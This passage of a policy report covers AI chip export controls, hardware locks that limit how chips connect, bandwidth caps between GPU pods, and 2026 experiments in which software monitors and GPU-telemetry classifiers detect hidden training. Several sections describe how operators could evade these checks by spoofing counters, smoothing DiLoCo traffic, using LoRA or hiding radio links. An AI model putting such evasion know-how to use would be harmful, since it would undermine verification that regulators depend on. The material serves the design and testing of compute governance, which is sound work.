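Without a bandwidth condition, a buyer might still have combined many smaller chips, each scoring below 4,800. BIS therefore added a limit on performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a score of at least 1,600 now needed a licence if its density was 5.92 or more. If a maker cut an 800 mm² design with a score of 4,800 into two 400 mm² chips, each would score only 2,400 but still have a density of 6, so it would need a licence. If the maker cut the design into quarters, each chip would score 1,200, below the 1,600 threshold. BIS presumably judged that chips this small would be too inconvenient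 to combine. Chips in a further tier, with lower densities, could be exported to China if the seller notified BIS in advance and BIS did not object.

The 600 GB/s threshold had also kept fast gaming graphics cards out of the rule, because they can have high processing scores but usually connect to other chips only through PCIe. After removing the threshold, BIS needed another way to separate these cards from training chips. It based the distinction on whether the maker had designed or marketed the chip for data centres, and it made consumer chips with high scores eligible for the notification procedure. A maker's marketing is a weaker basis for a distinction than a measured speed, and BIS asked for comments on how to define these chips more precisely.

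NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic than the H800 but restored the full 900 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, since the rule no longer limited it. In April 2025, NVIDIA told investors that the US government had begun to require a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. This made bandwidth a criterion again, though through a notice to one company rather than a general rule.

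### A request for chips that cannot be combined

In the 2023 rule, BIS also asked the public to suggest a different kind of technical limit, one that would prevent controlled chips from working together in large enough numbers to train the most capable models. Chips with such a limit could then be exempt from the licence requirement.

In an example BIS offered, a product might contain up to 256 accelerators with fast links among themselves but limit traffic with anything outside to 1 GB/s in at least one direction. The chips would authenticate each other with cryptographic signatures, using private keys stored in tamper-proof hardware. A customer could train small or medium-sized models on one set but would struggle to join many sets into a large cluster.

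This limit of 1 GB/s is much stricter than the 2022 limit. In DeepSeek's cluster, 256 GPUs could together send 12,800 GB/s to other servers. In the two-rack example, each rack sent out 72 GB of summed gradients in 5 milliseconds. At 1 GB/s, sending them would take 72 seconds at every training step.

BIS wanted proposals that would be difficult to circumvent, along with estimates of their cost, time to market and likely demand. The deadline was 18 December 2023. Demand matters because a chip maker has little reason to develop a restricted product unless the exemption opens a market it could not otherwise reach. Researchers have continued to work on the idea. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues described an option with the same goal, which limits a cluster through its encryption keys.

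### What a datasheet can and cannot settle

The 2022 limit was unusually easy to check. BIS told exporters to use the highest transfer rate and processing speed that the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, so nobody had to visit a data centre or get the customer's cooperation. A manufacturer could in principle publish a false figure, but its other customers rely on the same figure and would probably notice.

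The limit was not entirely clear. The rule covered chips that were "programmable to have" the higher rate, so a chip that NVIDIA had slowed with a reversible setting would still have needed a licence, and a brochure can't show whether a setting is reversible. At least one company also asked BIS to explain how to add up the transfer rate over all inputs and outputs. BIS replied in the 2023 rule that it was keeping the transfer-rate criterion, although the new definition doesn't contain it. The reply looks like a leftover from an earlier draft.

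The larger problem was that the 600 GB/s threshold, which separated the A100 from slower products, had no clear connection to what training requires. DeepSeek trained a large model on GPUs that communicated between servers at 50 GB/s in each direction, so a limit intended to stop such training would have to start well below that rate.

Limiting other activities would require different thresholds. Zhao and colleagues calculate that a model like theirs could produce at most about 67 tokens per second for a user if its experts communicated over 400 Gb/s InfiniBand, and about 1,200 over the faster links of an NVIDIA NVL72 rack. These untested theoretical ceilings suggest that a moderate bandwidth limit could make a model much slower to use while still allowing its developer to train it.

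A limit on a product also doesn't restrict how many a customer buys or what the customer does with them. The definition of a controlled chip did not prevent DeepSeek from connecting 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384, and that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over 2,000. They don't specify which constraints, but a shortage of chips may have limited DeepSeek more than the speed of the links did. A company could also avoid the need for an export by renting chips in another country, which BIS acknowledged as a concern in 2023.

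Since October 2022, a BIS rule on use has required exporters to get a licence for many items they know will go into a Chinese supercomputer. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops (10¹⁷ operations per second) of 64-bit performance, or 200 of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet. This rule may be why NVIDIA also cut the H800's 64-bit performance, a change that did not affect the chip's own score.

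This rule comes closer to the activity that worried BIS, but it is much harder to check. One company pointed out that a Chinese computer could be below the threshold when an exporter supplied it, and its owner could later quietly add parts from other suppliers. BIS replied that it expected exporters to weigh the information they received in the normal course of business, not to get a statement from every computer user in China.

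## Fixed sets of chips: building a connection limit into the hardware

In 2023, BIS asked for a kind of design with fast links inside a group of chips and a slow connection to everything else. Researchers call this a fixed set. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced it under that name in a RAND working paper, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, in January 2024, weeks after BIS's deadline. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, lists selling chips in fixed sets among the mechanisms that could help a chip earn a security certificate for export.

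### How a chip would recognise its own set

O'Gara and colleagues outline a fixed set in which the maker authorises each chip in advance to connect only with the others in its pod. A root of trust, a small protected circuit on which all the other checks depend, protects this arrangement. The chips also check their own firmware for alterations and the pod for extra chips, and stop working if they find either.

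The authentication and encryption methods already used on PCIe could supply most of the missing detail. One version might work like this:

1. Each chip receives an identity key at the factory. When the maker assembles a set of, say, 128 chips, it signs a list of their public keys and stores the list in every chip. An installer could do this at the data centre instead, but the owner would then have more opportunity to interfere.
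2. When a link starts, the two chips authenticate each other, and each looks for the other's key on its list.
3. If both checks pass, the chips agree on a session key and open the link at full speed.
4. If either check fails, the port stays closed or drops to a low speed.

If chips checked identities only at the start, an attacker could wait until two genuine chips had authenticated each other and then splice a different device into the line. Encrypting and authenticating all the traffic defeats this attack, since the new device doesn't have the session key. For chips without the circuits to do this, O'Gara and colleagues suggest occasional random challenges, which would be less secure.

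A set needs some connection to the outside, because users' questions, training data and the model itself have to get in. That connection is slow, and its limit has to apply to the set as a whole. If the maker capped each of the 128 chips at 1 GB/s instead, the set could still send 128 GB/s, about as much as a pod of that size needed in the training run of a leading 2024 model.

Broken chips are a harder problem. James Petrie and Onni Aarne report in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. At that rate, a set of 128 chips would have one about every two weeks. Many interruptions require only a restart, but some chips will fail permanently. The maker could include spares from the start. This is easier in a rack like the NVL72, where every chip connects through central switches, than in the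 grid Google uses for its TPUs, where a failed chip disrupts its neighbours' routes.

The maker could also sign a new list that includes a replacement chip. O'Gara and colleagues leave open how to do this securely. The list would at least need a version number that the owner can't roll back. Otherwise, an owner could report a working chip as dead, keep it connected to members that still use the old list, and gain an extra chip each time.

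### An adjustable cap instead of a fixed set

O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, but the owner can connect it to any other authorised chip, up to a limit on the number of chips or their total bandwidth. A regulator or another trusted body can change the limit, and the chips periodically check for the current one.

The limit must cap the number of chips in the whole cluster, not just the number of partners each chip has. In ring all-reduce, a common method of combining gradients, each chip exchanges data only with its two neighbours in a ring, so in principle 100,000 chips could train together with two partners each.

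An adjustable cap can change with technology and policy, but it depends on an authority whose signing key becomes a valuable target. An attacker who stole that key could raise the cap on every chip at once, while breaking into one fixed set would remove the limit only for that set.

The owner could also block the message that lowers the cap. For this kind of problem, Petrie and Aarne suggest chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, which also specifies the oldest version of the rules they may run. The licence can arrive by any channel, so the chips don't need an internet connection. If each licence lasts three months, an owner can ignore a new rule for up to three months.

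### A guarantee processor on the data path

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, would let the same hardware enforce many different rules. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), published on computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, sets two conditions. First, nobody should be able to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. Second, decision-makers should be able to change the rules without new hardware.

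Petrie and Aarne propose two main components. A guarantee processor, whose design outsiders can inspect, checks whether the accelerator's work complies with the rules. A secure enclosure protects both from tampering.

They place the guarantee processor at an "interlock", a point through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass. From there it can read traffic, record where it goes, and block it. It also controls the encryption keys, and therefore which other devices can read the data. It might also read the accelerator's memory, although NVIDIA's confidential mode blocked this in April 2025.

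The processor's location determines which traffic it can monitor. Petrie and Aarne favour putting it on the network card, because companies other than the accelerator's maker could modify or replace the card. There it could monitor traffic to other racks but not the much larger NVLink traffic inside the rack. That may be enough to enforce a limit between pods, if nobody secretly extends the NVLink network to a second rack. A processor inside the accelerator could monitor both networks but would need the chip maker's cooperation.

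To form a cluster, the devices would follow these steps:

1. The operator declares which devices will send data to which others.
2. Each guarantee processor finds its own partners in this plan and asks an outside authority for permission to send to them. The authority can set limits on bandwidth or time. It returns a signed approval and the partners' public keys.
3. Each processor creates a random key for the data it will send, encrypts that key separately for each approved partner, and sends it to them.
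4. The partners recover the key, check the approval if required, and begin to decrypt the data.

An authority that receives the full plan can count all the chips in a ring, whereas a limit on each chip's partners does not reveal the total. In another version, the processors look up the public keys in a local table, so the traffic is still encrypted but no outsider has to approve the cluster.

Each sender uses one key for all its partners, so an attacker who breaks into one device can read and forge messages from every device that sends to it. This exposes less than Ultra Ethernet's cluster mode, where one stolen group key exposes the whole domain. Switches that add up gradients would need guarantee processors too.

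The enclosure can either reveal tampering or respond to it. Seals and cameras that reveal tampering may be enough for a verifier who wants to know what happened, but preventing future misuse requires a response. For example, sensors could monitor a conductive mesh in the enclosure wall and, if someone cuts the mesh, release a stored electric charge that destroys the chip. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power is off. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip.

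Petrie and Aarne think states can probably break into the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. This matters especially for connection limits because, as O'Gara and colleagues warned, a few compromised devices could carry gradients between many pods.

### How slow the outside connection has to be

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calculates a bandwidth limit between pods that would still allow a model to answer users. It proposes enforcing this limit with special network equipment instead of special chips. A physical switch would give each pod either about 1 megabit per second (Mb/s) or the normal 400 Gb/s, and inspectors and cameras would monitor the switch's position.

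Their example is Llama 3.1, a 405-billion-parameter model that Meta trained mostly in pods of 128 H100s. With two bytes per entry, its gradient list takes up about 810 GB. The pods exchanged these lists after every batch of training text, about every 6.2 seconds, so each pod needed

810 GB / 6.2 s ≈ 131 GB/s

in each direction. Text needs far less. Meta reported that 16 GPUs could read 5,000 tokens of users' text per second, which scales to 40,000 for a pod of 128. One of the model's 128,000 possible tokens fits in 17 bits, so the pod needs

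40,000 × 17 / 8 = 85,000 bytes per second,

or 85 KB/s. Ordinary training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as reading text.

Developers trying to evade a limit would reduce their traffic. Scher and Thiergart assume that such developers could exchange gradients 100 times less often and compress each exchange 100-fold, which lowers the bandwidth needed for training to 13.1 MB/s. Scher and Thiergart propose a limit of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s), which is enough for the text but only about a hundredth of what the reduced training traffic needs.

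The same calculation shows how much weaker the 1 GB/s limit in BIS's 2023 example would be for a pod of this size:

| Activity of a 128-GPU pod | Needs, each way | With a limit of 1 GB/s | With a limit of 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 GB/s | About 130 times slower | About a million times slower |
| Training with 10,000 times less traffic | 13.1 MB/s | Not slowed | About 100 times slower |
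| Reading users' text | 85 KB/s | Not slowed | Not slowed |
| Loading the model | 810 GB in total | 13.5 minutes | 75 days |

Since no operator could wait 75 days to load a model, Scher and Thiergart would occasionally allow a fast connection, perhaps every 48 hours. Operators could also use these fast periods to exchange gradients. But with only one exchange per period, each pod would process about 28,000 batches between exchanges, and the experiments they cite went no higher than 500.

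They also consider pipeline parallelism, in which each pod holds different layers of the model and passes activations to the next. If each token requires sending 5,000 16-bit numbers, a 1 Mb/s link can carry 12.5 tokens per second. Even with 100-fold compression, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's run.

The limit leaves much less margin for serving users. nacicankaya's estimate for H100s implies that a pod of 128 would produce about 192,500 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, that requires 3.3 Mb/s, more than three times the proposed limit. A 4 Mb/s limit would allow this, but it would reduce the slowdown of the low-traffic training in the table from about 100 times to 26. At nacicankaya's 250 bytes per token, most of it overhead, the pod would need 385 Mb/s, and a limit that high wouldn't slow this training at all.

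Scher and Thiergart think compression could bring text below one bit per token, and suggest smaller pods for operators who want to serve more users. A limit of 1 Mb/s could therefore work, but each pod would need equipment that strips overhead and compresses the text. Pods that produce images or video might need an exemption and closer supervision.

Hidden connections are another risk. A 5G modem inside the pod could provide 500 Mb/s, nearly five times what the low-traffic training needs. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

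A bandwidth limit also can't stop training that uses most of its computing to generate text for the model to learn from. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts at a task, already works partly this way. Pods under the limit could generate the attempts as if they were serving users, and receive updated parameters during the fast periods. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that their limit might not slow such training much.

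### Old chips, larger pods and changing clusters

A new lock doesn't affect chips people already own. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that older chips would keep running for years with few or no guarantees. Firmware updates could reach some of them. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024), Petrie describes an update that disables a chip unless it has a current licence. He estimates that existing chips could support it within a year if they have certain fairly common security features. But the update controls only whether a chip runs, not which other chips it connects to.

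Operators could also add guarantee processors to older machines by replacing their network cards. Scher and Thiergart's switches would work with any chip if the owner lets inspectors into the building. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) predicts modest near-term benefits from fixed sets, especially from facility limits that operators can install quickly, but warns that advances in distributed training could soon weaken them.

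Sealing chips into fixed sets also limits training less as pods grow. With perfect scaling, a sealed set of 128 H800s would take about two and a half years to repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3. A set of 9,600 chips, the number in a TPU 8t pod, would take 12 days even if each chip were no faster than an H800.

The size limit for a set should therefore be based on its total computing power, not on its number of chips or on what the seller calls a pod. Regulators would have to review the limit as training became more efficient. Sets they had already approved would stay on the market, and a developer might later be able to train a worrying model on one.

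Some owners also have good reasons to rearrange their chips. *Google TPUs Series* describes how Google wires chips permanently into blocks of 64, then uses optical switches to connect the blocks into larger TPU pods in different ways. A fixed set of several thousand chips would prevent the owner from combining blocks from different sets. A maker could instead seal each block of 64 and require approval for connections between blocks, but this is no longer really a fixed set. With FlexHEG, the operator could declare a new plan for each job. The approval service would then have to be fast and reliable, because a failure could leave a whole cluster idle.

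### The wait for new silicon

Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip makers would need one to four years to add FlexHEG to all leading designs. The new chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years from the day the makers start work. Even if the makers had started in April 2025, when the estimate appeared, the change would not be complete until between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies were planning.

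They propose adding the parts to existing machines first. If integration turns out to be simple, they think operators could deploy FlexHEG within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait for the accelerator makers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that their network equipment would take less than two years, which makes it the better choice for an urgent agreement that allows inspections. The equipment would also be easier to abandon, since a government that left the agreement could reconnect the cables.

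### Who can be trusted with the lock

A manufacturer could secretly keep copies of the identity keys, build in a hidden way to bypass the limit, or produce some chips without the limit. If workers add the guarantee processor after the chips leave the factory, someone could also divert chips before that step.

Petrie and Aarne propose several defences. Outsiders could compare a published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. Three processors from different makers could check the same rule and decide by majority, so that one with a hidden flaw couldn't decide alone. Each party that monitors production could publish its own table of device keys, and others could check the tables for differences. These methods make cheating harder, but rival states might still not agree on a chip they both trust. One alternative is to use network taps that don't require jointly trusted chips.

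Even an honestly built lock could be abused. A vendor might use it to force customers to buy its other products, or a government might use it to shut down a foreign competitor. O'Gara and colleagues warn that such mechanisms could also expand state surveillance. CNAS (2024), an American think tank, notes that iPhones already use hardware controls to prevent people from installing unauthorised apps. This example shows that such locks can work at scale, but can also give the vendor lasting power over a device someone else owns.

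Petrie and Aarne's main reply is to require several parties to approve each change. If three of the five parties must sign, no single government or company can impose a new restriction. The requirement could be stricter for major changes. But it doesn't protect an owner against three signatories who act together, and a deadlock could delay an urgent security update.

The designers could also guarantee a minimum level of service that nobody can withdraw, so that owners could keep using their chips at reduced speed whatever the signatories decide. But if someone finds a security flaw in this basic mode, nobody can fix it without the owner's cooperation. A fixed set that accepts no new instructions after the sale gives the vendor and the government less power, which is an argument for accepting its inflexibility.

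### What exists so far

Nobody seems to have built a complete fixed set or FlexHEG system. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use in detail. These measurements may help identify the type of work, but the prototype doesn't control the links. Network cards with encryption circuits are common, and there are open-source designs for security processors.

Enclosures have a longer history. In April 2025, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest security rating under the FIPS 140 standard. Petrie and Aarne knew of no public report that anyone had defeated the security of these devices, though researchers had done so with an older IBM device. An enclosure for accelerators would have to fit different hardware and remove much more heat.

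Their roadmap for an independent working version would cost $10 million to $100 million. They allow 2 to 10 person-years to adapt existing methods into an enclosure that reveals tampering, and 10 to 40 to design the guarantee processor. Building an enclosure that could withstand an open attack by a state would be a separate project, which they suggest might suit governments with access to classified research.

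## A 2026 experiment with bandwidth limits watched by software

A connection limit built into chips is years away, but an operator can install a program today that counts the traffic between servers and raises an alarm when there is too much. Sarbakysh and Moskvin built such a monitor for *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (2026). They ran training and inference (using a finished model to answer requests) on the same small cluster to see whether the traffic differed enough to tell them apart. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for a limit of 1 Mb/s between pods, supervised the project.

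### Four GPUs and one link

The cluster had two nodes, or servers, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 GPUs. The GPUs within a node communicated over PCIe at about 32 GB/s because this A100 setup had no NVLink. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link, which can carry 12.5 GB/s in each direction, joined the nodes.

A small program on each node read the traffic counters every 15 seconds and sent them to a database. It recorded the bytes and packets that passed between the nodes, the bytes that crossed PCIe inside each node, and a running total. Sarbakysh and Moskvin mostly worked with five-minute averages, each covering about 20 samples. Gradient exchanges happen in bursts that last milliseconds, so their graphs of training show a flat line even though the real traffic spiked repeatedly to near the link's full speed.

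The experiment used two language models, Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and a smaller mixture-of-experts model. Each was trained across both nodes, with its parameters split over all four GPUs. The nodes therefore had to send each other parameters as well as gradients at every step, which created more traffic than exchanging gradients alone.

For inference, the experiment used Llama 2 70B to answer text questions on a single node, Stable Diffusion XL to generate images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, and Wan2.2 to generate five-second video clips.

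| Job | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | About 1 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Answering in text | About 10 KB/s on average, with short peaks |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 KB/s |
| Generating video | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between peaks |
| Loading a model | Briefly above 1 MB/s |
| Low-communication training | Mostly none, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |

Training used roughly 100,000 times as much bandwidth as text inference. Even image generation used only about 1/3,000 of the 2 GB/s of a typical training run, a much wider gap than the "order of magnitude" stated in the study's caption.

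### One megabyte per second for how many chips?

Sarbakysh and Moskvin propose a limit of 1 MB/s between nodes. Their monitor raises an alert when traffic exceeds that rate or when more than 2 GB passes in an hour. They chose these thresholds largely by looking at graphs of the same runs they tested them on, so it is to be expected that the thresholds separate those runs correctly. A stronger test would fix the thresholds first and then apply them to new workloads.

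The two alerts are also slightly inconsistent, because an operator could obey the speed limit and still set off the volume alert. A node that sends 1 MB/s for an hour sends 3.6 GB. Image generation would also set off the volume alert if it continued at its peak rate. The image test handled only one request every two seconds. If traffic grows in proportion to requests, the service would reach 1 MB/s at about 0.7 images per second, which is a very low rate for a commercial product.

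A larger group of chips needs a higher limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a GPU serving DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, produces up to about 10,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, a node of 72 such GPUs would need

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 MB/s,

which is already over their limit. Actual demand may be much lower. From Google's monthly token count, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a rack equivalent to about 100 H100s receives only 20 KB/s of text.

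*Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from the verification technology company Lucid Computing, caps bandwidth at 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) for a rack of 72 GPUs, so that the rack can also process many images. That is 1,000 times the limit Scher and Thiergart proposed for a pod of 128. A rule would have to specify the limit per GPU or per unit of computing power, and the kinds of output the operator may produce.

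As under Scher and Thiergart's limit, loading a model needs an exception, because Llama 2 70B, at about 140 GB, would take 39 hours to load at 1 MB/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional bursts, judging the total over a longer period, or sending each model through a server that the verifier trusts to check it first. They also point out that a model load travels in one direction, unlike training traffic, which gives the monitor another way to tell the two apart.

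### From fifteen days to a few hours

A hard cap at 1 MB/s would be devastating for ordinary training between nodes. The gradients of a 671-billion-parameter model take up

671 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 1.342 TB.

Sending them once at 1 MB/s would take 1.342 million seconds, or about 15.5 days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin use ten seconds as a rough figure for a normal training step, so the limit would make each step more than 100,000 times longer, and a thousand steps would take over 42 years.

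Someone who wanted to train under such a limit would choose a method that communicates less. In DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, several groups of GPUs start with the same parameters *θ*. Each group *i* trains its own copy for many steps, ending with different parameters *θ*ᵢ, and then shares only the overall change:

Δᵢ = *θ* − *θ*ᵢ

The groups average these changes, update the shared model and start again. If they train for 500 steps between exchanges, one exchange replaces 500.

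Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained Llama 3.1 8B this way, with a complete copy on each node. Total traffic fell from over 10 TB to about 100 GB, but the monitor still detected the run. Each exchange produced a peak of 150 to 200 MB/s, thousands of times the normal level for text inference.

This shows that the monitor can catch basic DiLoCo when the trainer makes no effort to smooth the traffic. An evader could spread each exchange over the next round of training. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version, already sends the model in pieces rather than all at once. An alarm triggered by traffic peaks would be much less useful against smoothed traffic, and the total volume would matter more.

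The 100-fold compression that Scher and Thiergart assumed would shrink each exchange for the 671-billion-parameter model to 13.4 GB, which takes 3.7 hours to send at 1 MB/s. The 500 steps between exchanges take 1.4 hours at ten seconds per step. If the GPUs kept calculating while the data moved, the cap would slow the run by a factor of about 2.7. Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit of 1 Mb/s would slow it by a factor of about 21.

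That calculation favours the evader, because it assumes that heavy compression and rare exchanges work together without damaging the model. But it weakens Sarbakysh and Moskvin's argument that longer training is a minor concern because a reasonable limit would slow it by something like 100 times. Whether their limit slows training that much depends on how well compressed DiLoCo works at large scale, which they didn't test.

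### A pod too small to hold the model

Each group in DiLoCo needs enough memory for a complete copy of the model, a weakness that a regulator could use. It must also store gradients and the optimiser's records of earlier updates. Lucid Computing puts the total at 8 to 16 bytes per parameter, or 5.4 to 10.7 TB for a 671-billion-parameter model. Eight H100s have only 0.64 TB between them, but a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs has about 13.5 TB, enough to hold all of this.

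Lucid Computing therefore proposes pods just large enough to serve the biggest existing models. In its example, developers serve a 6-trillion-parameter model from one rack, and an evader tries to train a model ten times larger. Even at 8 bytes per parameter, the new model would need 480 TB of memory, or about 36 racks. A pod could not hold a full copy of the model, so DiLoCo would no longer work with one copy per pod.

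The evader could instead split the model's layers among the pods, as a method called SWARM does. Lucid Computing's answer is a router that sends every request to a randomly chosen pod. With 100 pods, a message would have a 1 in 100 chance of reaching the intended one. The router would also have to be the only way in, so pods could no longer search the web or run outside tools themselves. Developers would have to move those functions to other machines.

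Lucid Computing estimates that an evader would need at least 350 times as many GPU-hours, and more likely 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. These estimates need more checking than usual because an AI research tool produced the analysis, and nobody had built or attacked the system when the company published it. The memory obstacle also doesn't apply to smaller models, since a single rack could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters during training at 8 bytes per parameter. Lucid Computing says the guarantees are weaker for models below the current frontier.

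### Numbers from the prover's own computer

Even a well-chosen threshold is useless if the operator can change the measurements. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe their version as "trivially spoofable", because the monitor runs on the prover's machines and sends its results through the prover's software. An administrator could make the monitor divide every count by 1,000. The operator could also send data through an unmonitored network card, since the prototype covered only the main Ethernet card and PCIe.

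Slow sampling creates another gap, because a short burst can occur between two readings without setting off the speed alert. The hourly volume alert is useful here because the running total would still include the burst. Even so, the full hourly allowance of 2 GB can cross a 100 Gb/s link in 0.16 seconds. A hard cap avoids the problem because it also restricts traffic between readings.

In the study's proposed procedure, the verifier supplies the monitoring program, and the prover installs it and declares that it covers every link and reports accurately. The prover could support this declaration with a TPM or a trusted execution environment. Each addition would solve part of the problem:

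- **Signed counters.** The network card signs each reading together with a fresh number from the verifier. The operator then can't alter the reading or resend an old one, but the signature covers only traffic that passes through that card.
- **An attested monitor.** A signed report shows that the approved monitoring program is running. This is little help if the program gets its numbers from a driver that the operator has replaced.
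- **A protected path between them.** The monitor reads the counters through firmware that the operator can't change, so genuine software also receives genuine numbers.

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) conclude that GPU measurements need all three protections before an outsider can rely on them. The same reasoning applies to network counters. None of the three protections replaces a site inspection.

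Current GPUs fall well short of this. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) note that current GPUs offer little trusted telemetry and that a capable adversary can modify or imitate them. The researchers are developing measurements of how long operations take and how the GPU uses its memory, for cases where the verifier trusts neither the GPU nor the computer around it. They present these measurements as a complement to future accountability mechanisms.

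### Moving the limiter to a separate processor

A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processors and software. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero-Trust Multi-DPU* describes the BlueField-3, a 400 Gb/s model that can handle networking and security separately from the server's main processor. If all outside traffic passes through a DPU, the DPU can count the data and enforce the bandwidth limit.

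AMD describes a setup for its Pensando Salina DPU in which the device sits in the path of the network cable and uses the server's PCIe slot only for power. The server needs no special driver or monitoring program, and administrators manage the DPU over the network. Someone who takes over the server's operating system therefore doesn't automatically gain control of the limiter.

DPUs could also give more detailed records. A deployment guide from NVIDIA (2026) describes a telemetry service that runs on the BlueField-3. According to Tech Field Day, which hosts presentations by technology vendors, a BlueField DPU can send a record of every packet on connections of up to 800 Gb/s. If this works as advertised, it would close the 15-second gap, but it would also produce far more data about the operator's activities than a byte count does.

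Sarbakysh and Moskvin report that Amodo Design prototyped this kind of bandwidth limiter in 2026, using DPUs at the level of a tray, the removable unit that holds a few GPUs in a rack. *Fides*, an open-source project for testing network taps, identifies Amodo as a hardware firm working on taps. Sarbakysh and Moskvin regard the prototype's success as evidence that such limits are practical. Their short account gives no speeds or results from attempts to bypass the limiter, so it supports the basic idea but provides little evidence about the limiter's security.

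A tray in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack has one infrastructure processor for four GPUs, but each GPU also has its own fast network cards. An operator would have to remove those cards, cap them separately, or route their traffic through the limiter. NVLink traffic between trays would still bypass the limiter.

The owner of the data centre normally controls the DPU, so an outside verifier would need seals on the cables and either control of the limit or at least a signed report of the settings. For two countries that don't trust each other's equipment, Lucid Computing suggests installing two limiters in series, one from each side, so that traffic has to satisfy both.

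### Recognising training from the GPU's behaviour

A bandwidth limit can't detect training that stays inside a pod. Rahman and Tajdari instead looked for training on each GPU, using nine standard measurements from NVIDIA's management software, including power draw, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic. A program reads them once per second without looking at the model or its data, and it doesn't noticeably slow the GPU.

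Training leaves a physical trace in these readings because it takes about three times as much computation per token as inference. Both require a forward pass, but training adds a backward pass with about twice as many calculations. An operator can add idle time or mix in other work to hide this, but then the GPU trains more slowly.

Rahman and Tajdari collected about 1,400 runs on nine GPU models and used them to build a classifier that separates training from other workloads. It was correct 98.2% of the time, with a false-positive rate of about 3%. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs doing only permitted work would produce about 300 false alarms in each round of checks. The verifier could reduce that number by combining several readings or raising the threshold, but a higher threshold would miss more real training.

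The researchers then spent five rounds inventing ways to disguise training and retraining the classifier to recognise them. The disguises included slowing the GPU's clock, mixing training with inference and imitating cryptocurrency mining. To test each family of disguises, the researchers left it out of the classifier's training data. Average accuracy on these unseen families was 92.2%. The classifier detected between 43% and 87% of the training in the hardest cases, where the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier.

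The classifier did better when training used several GPUs, detecting at least 99.6% even in disguised runs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute this partly to patterns in NVLink traffic. None of their nine measurements records NVLink traffic directly, so the classifier must have picked up its effects on other readings. Their largest test used eight GPUs in one server, so it is unclear how well the method works on a full cluster.

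In 2024, Scher and Thiergart expected that it would be difficult to classify workloads from measurements such as power against a determined state. The new results are more encouraging, but they don't settle that question because Rahman and Tajdari's evaders could change only the workload. A state that owns the hardware might also change the readings.

### Reinforcement learning, small updates and larger clusters

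All of these methods work best against pre-training, in which a developer builds a new model from a large body of text and updates all its parameters. Reinforcement learning is harder to restrict, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledged, because much of it is ordinary inference. But the developer still has to load updated parameters into the pods, so the terms of the exception for model loading are important. A verifier that allows only models on an approved list could block these updates, whereas a general allowance for occasional bursts would let them through.

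Small fine-tuning updates are another weak point. LoRA, a common method, leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of additional ones. For a table of 8,192 by 8,192 parameters, a typical setting trains about 262,000 parameters instead of 67 million, or 0.4%. At that ratio, an update for the 671-billion-parameter model would be about 5 GB and take an hour and a half to send at 1 MB/s. With one exchange every 500 ten-second steps, the limit would hardly slow training.

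LoRA was also the hardest kind of training for the classifier to detect. It was the only disguise that escaped detection more than half the time, and it did so only when the evader knew how the classifier worked. Combining a bandwidth limit with GPU telemetry would therefore help less against LoRA than against training a large model inside one pod. How serious this is depends on the purpose of the rule, since LoRA adapts an existing model rather than creating a new one.

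*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference could become harder to distinguish as developers use more computing to generate answers and adapt models more often. A classifier would need regular retraining, and the rule might eventually have to limit more than training.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their test was small. Their text model fit on one node, so its GPUs did not need to exchange activations over the Ethernet link. Commercial services often spread a model over dozens of GPUs in several servers, and a limit of 1 MB/s between those servers would make the service unusable. The limit therefore has to apply at the boundary of the whole group of machines that serves one copy of the model. The study also left out research experiments and other uses of accelerators, such as weather simulation, that might look more like training.

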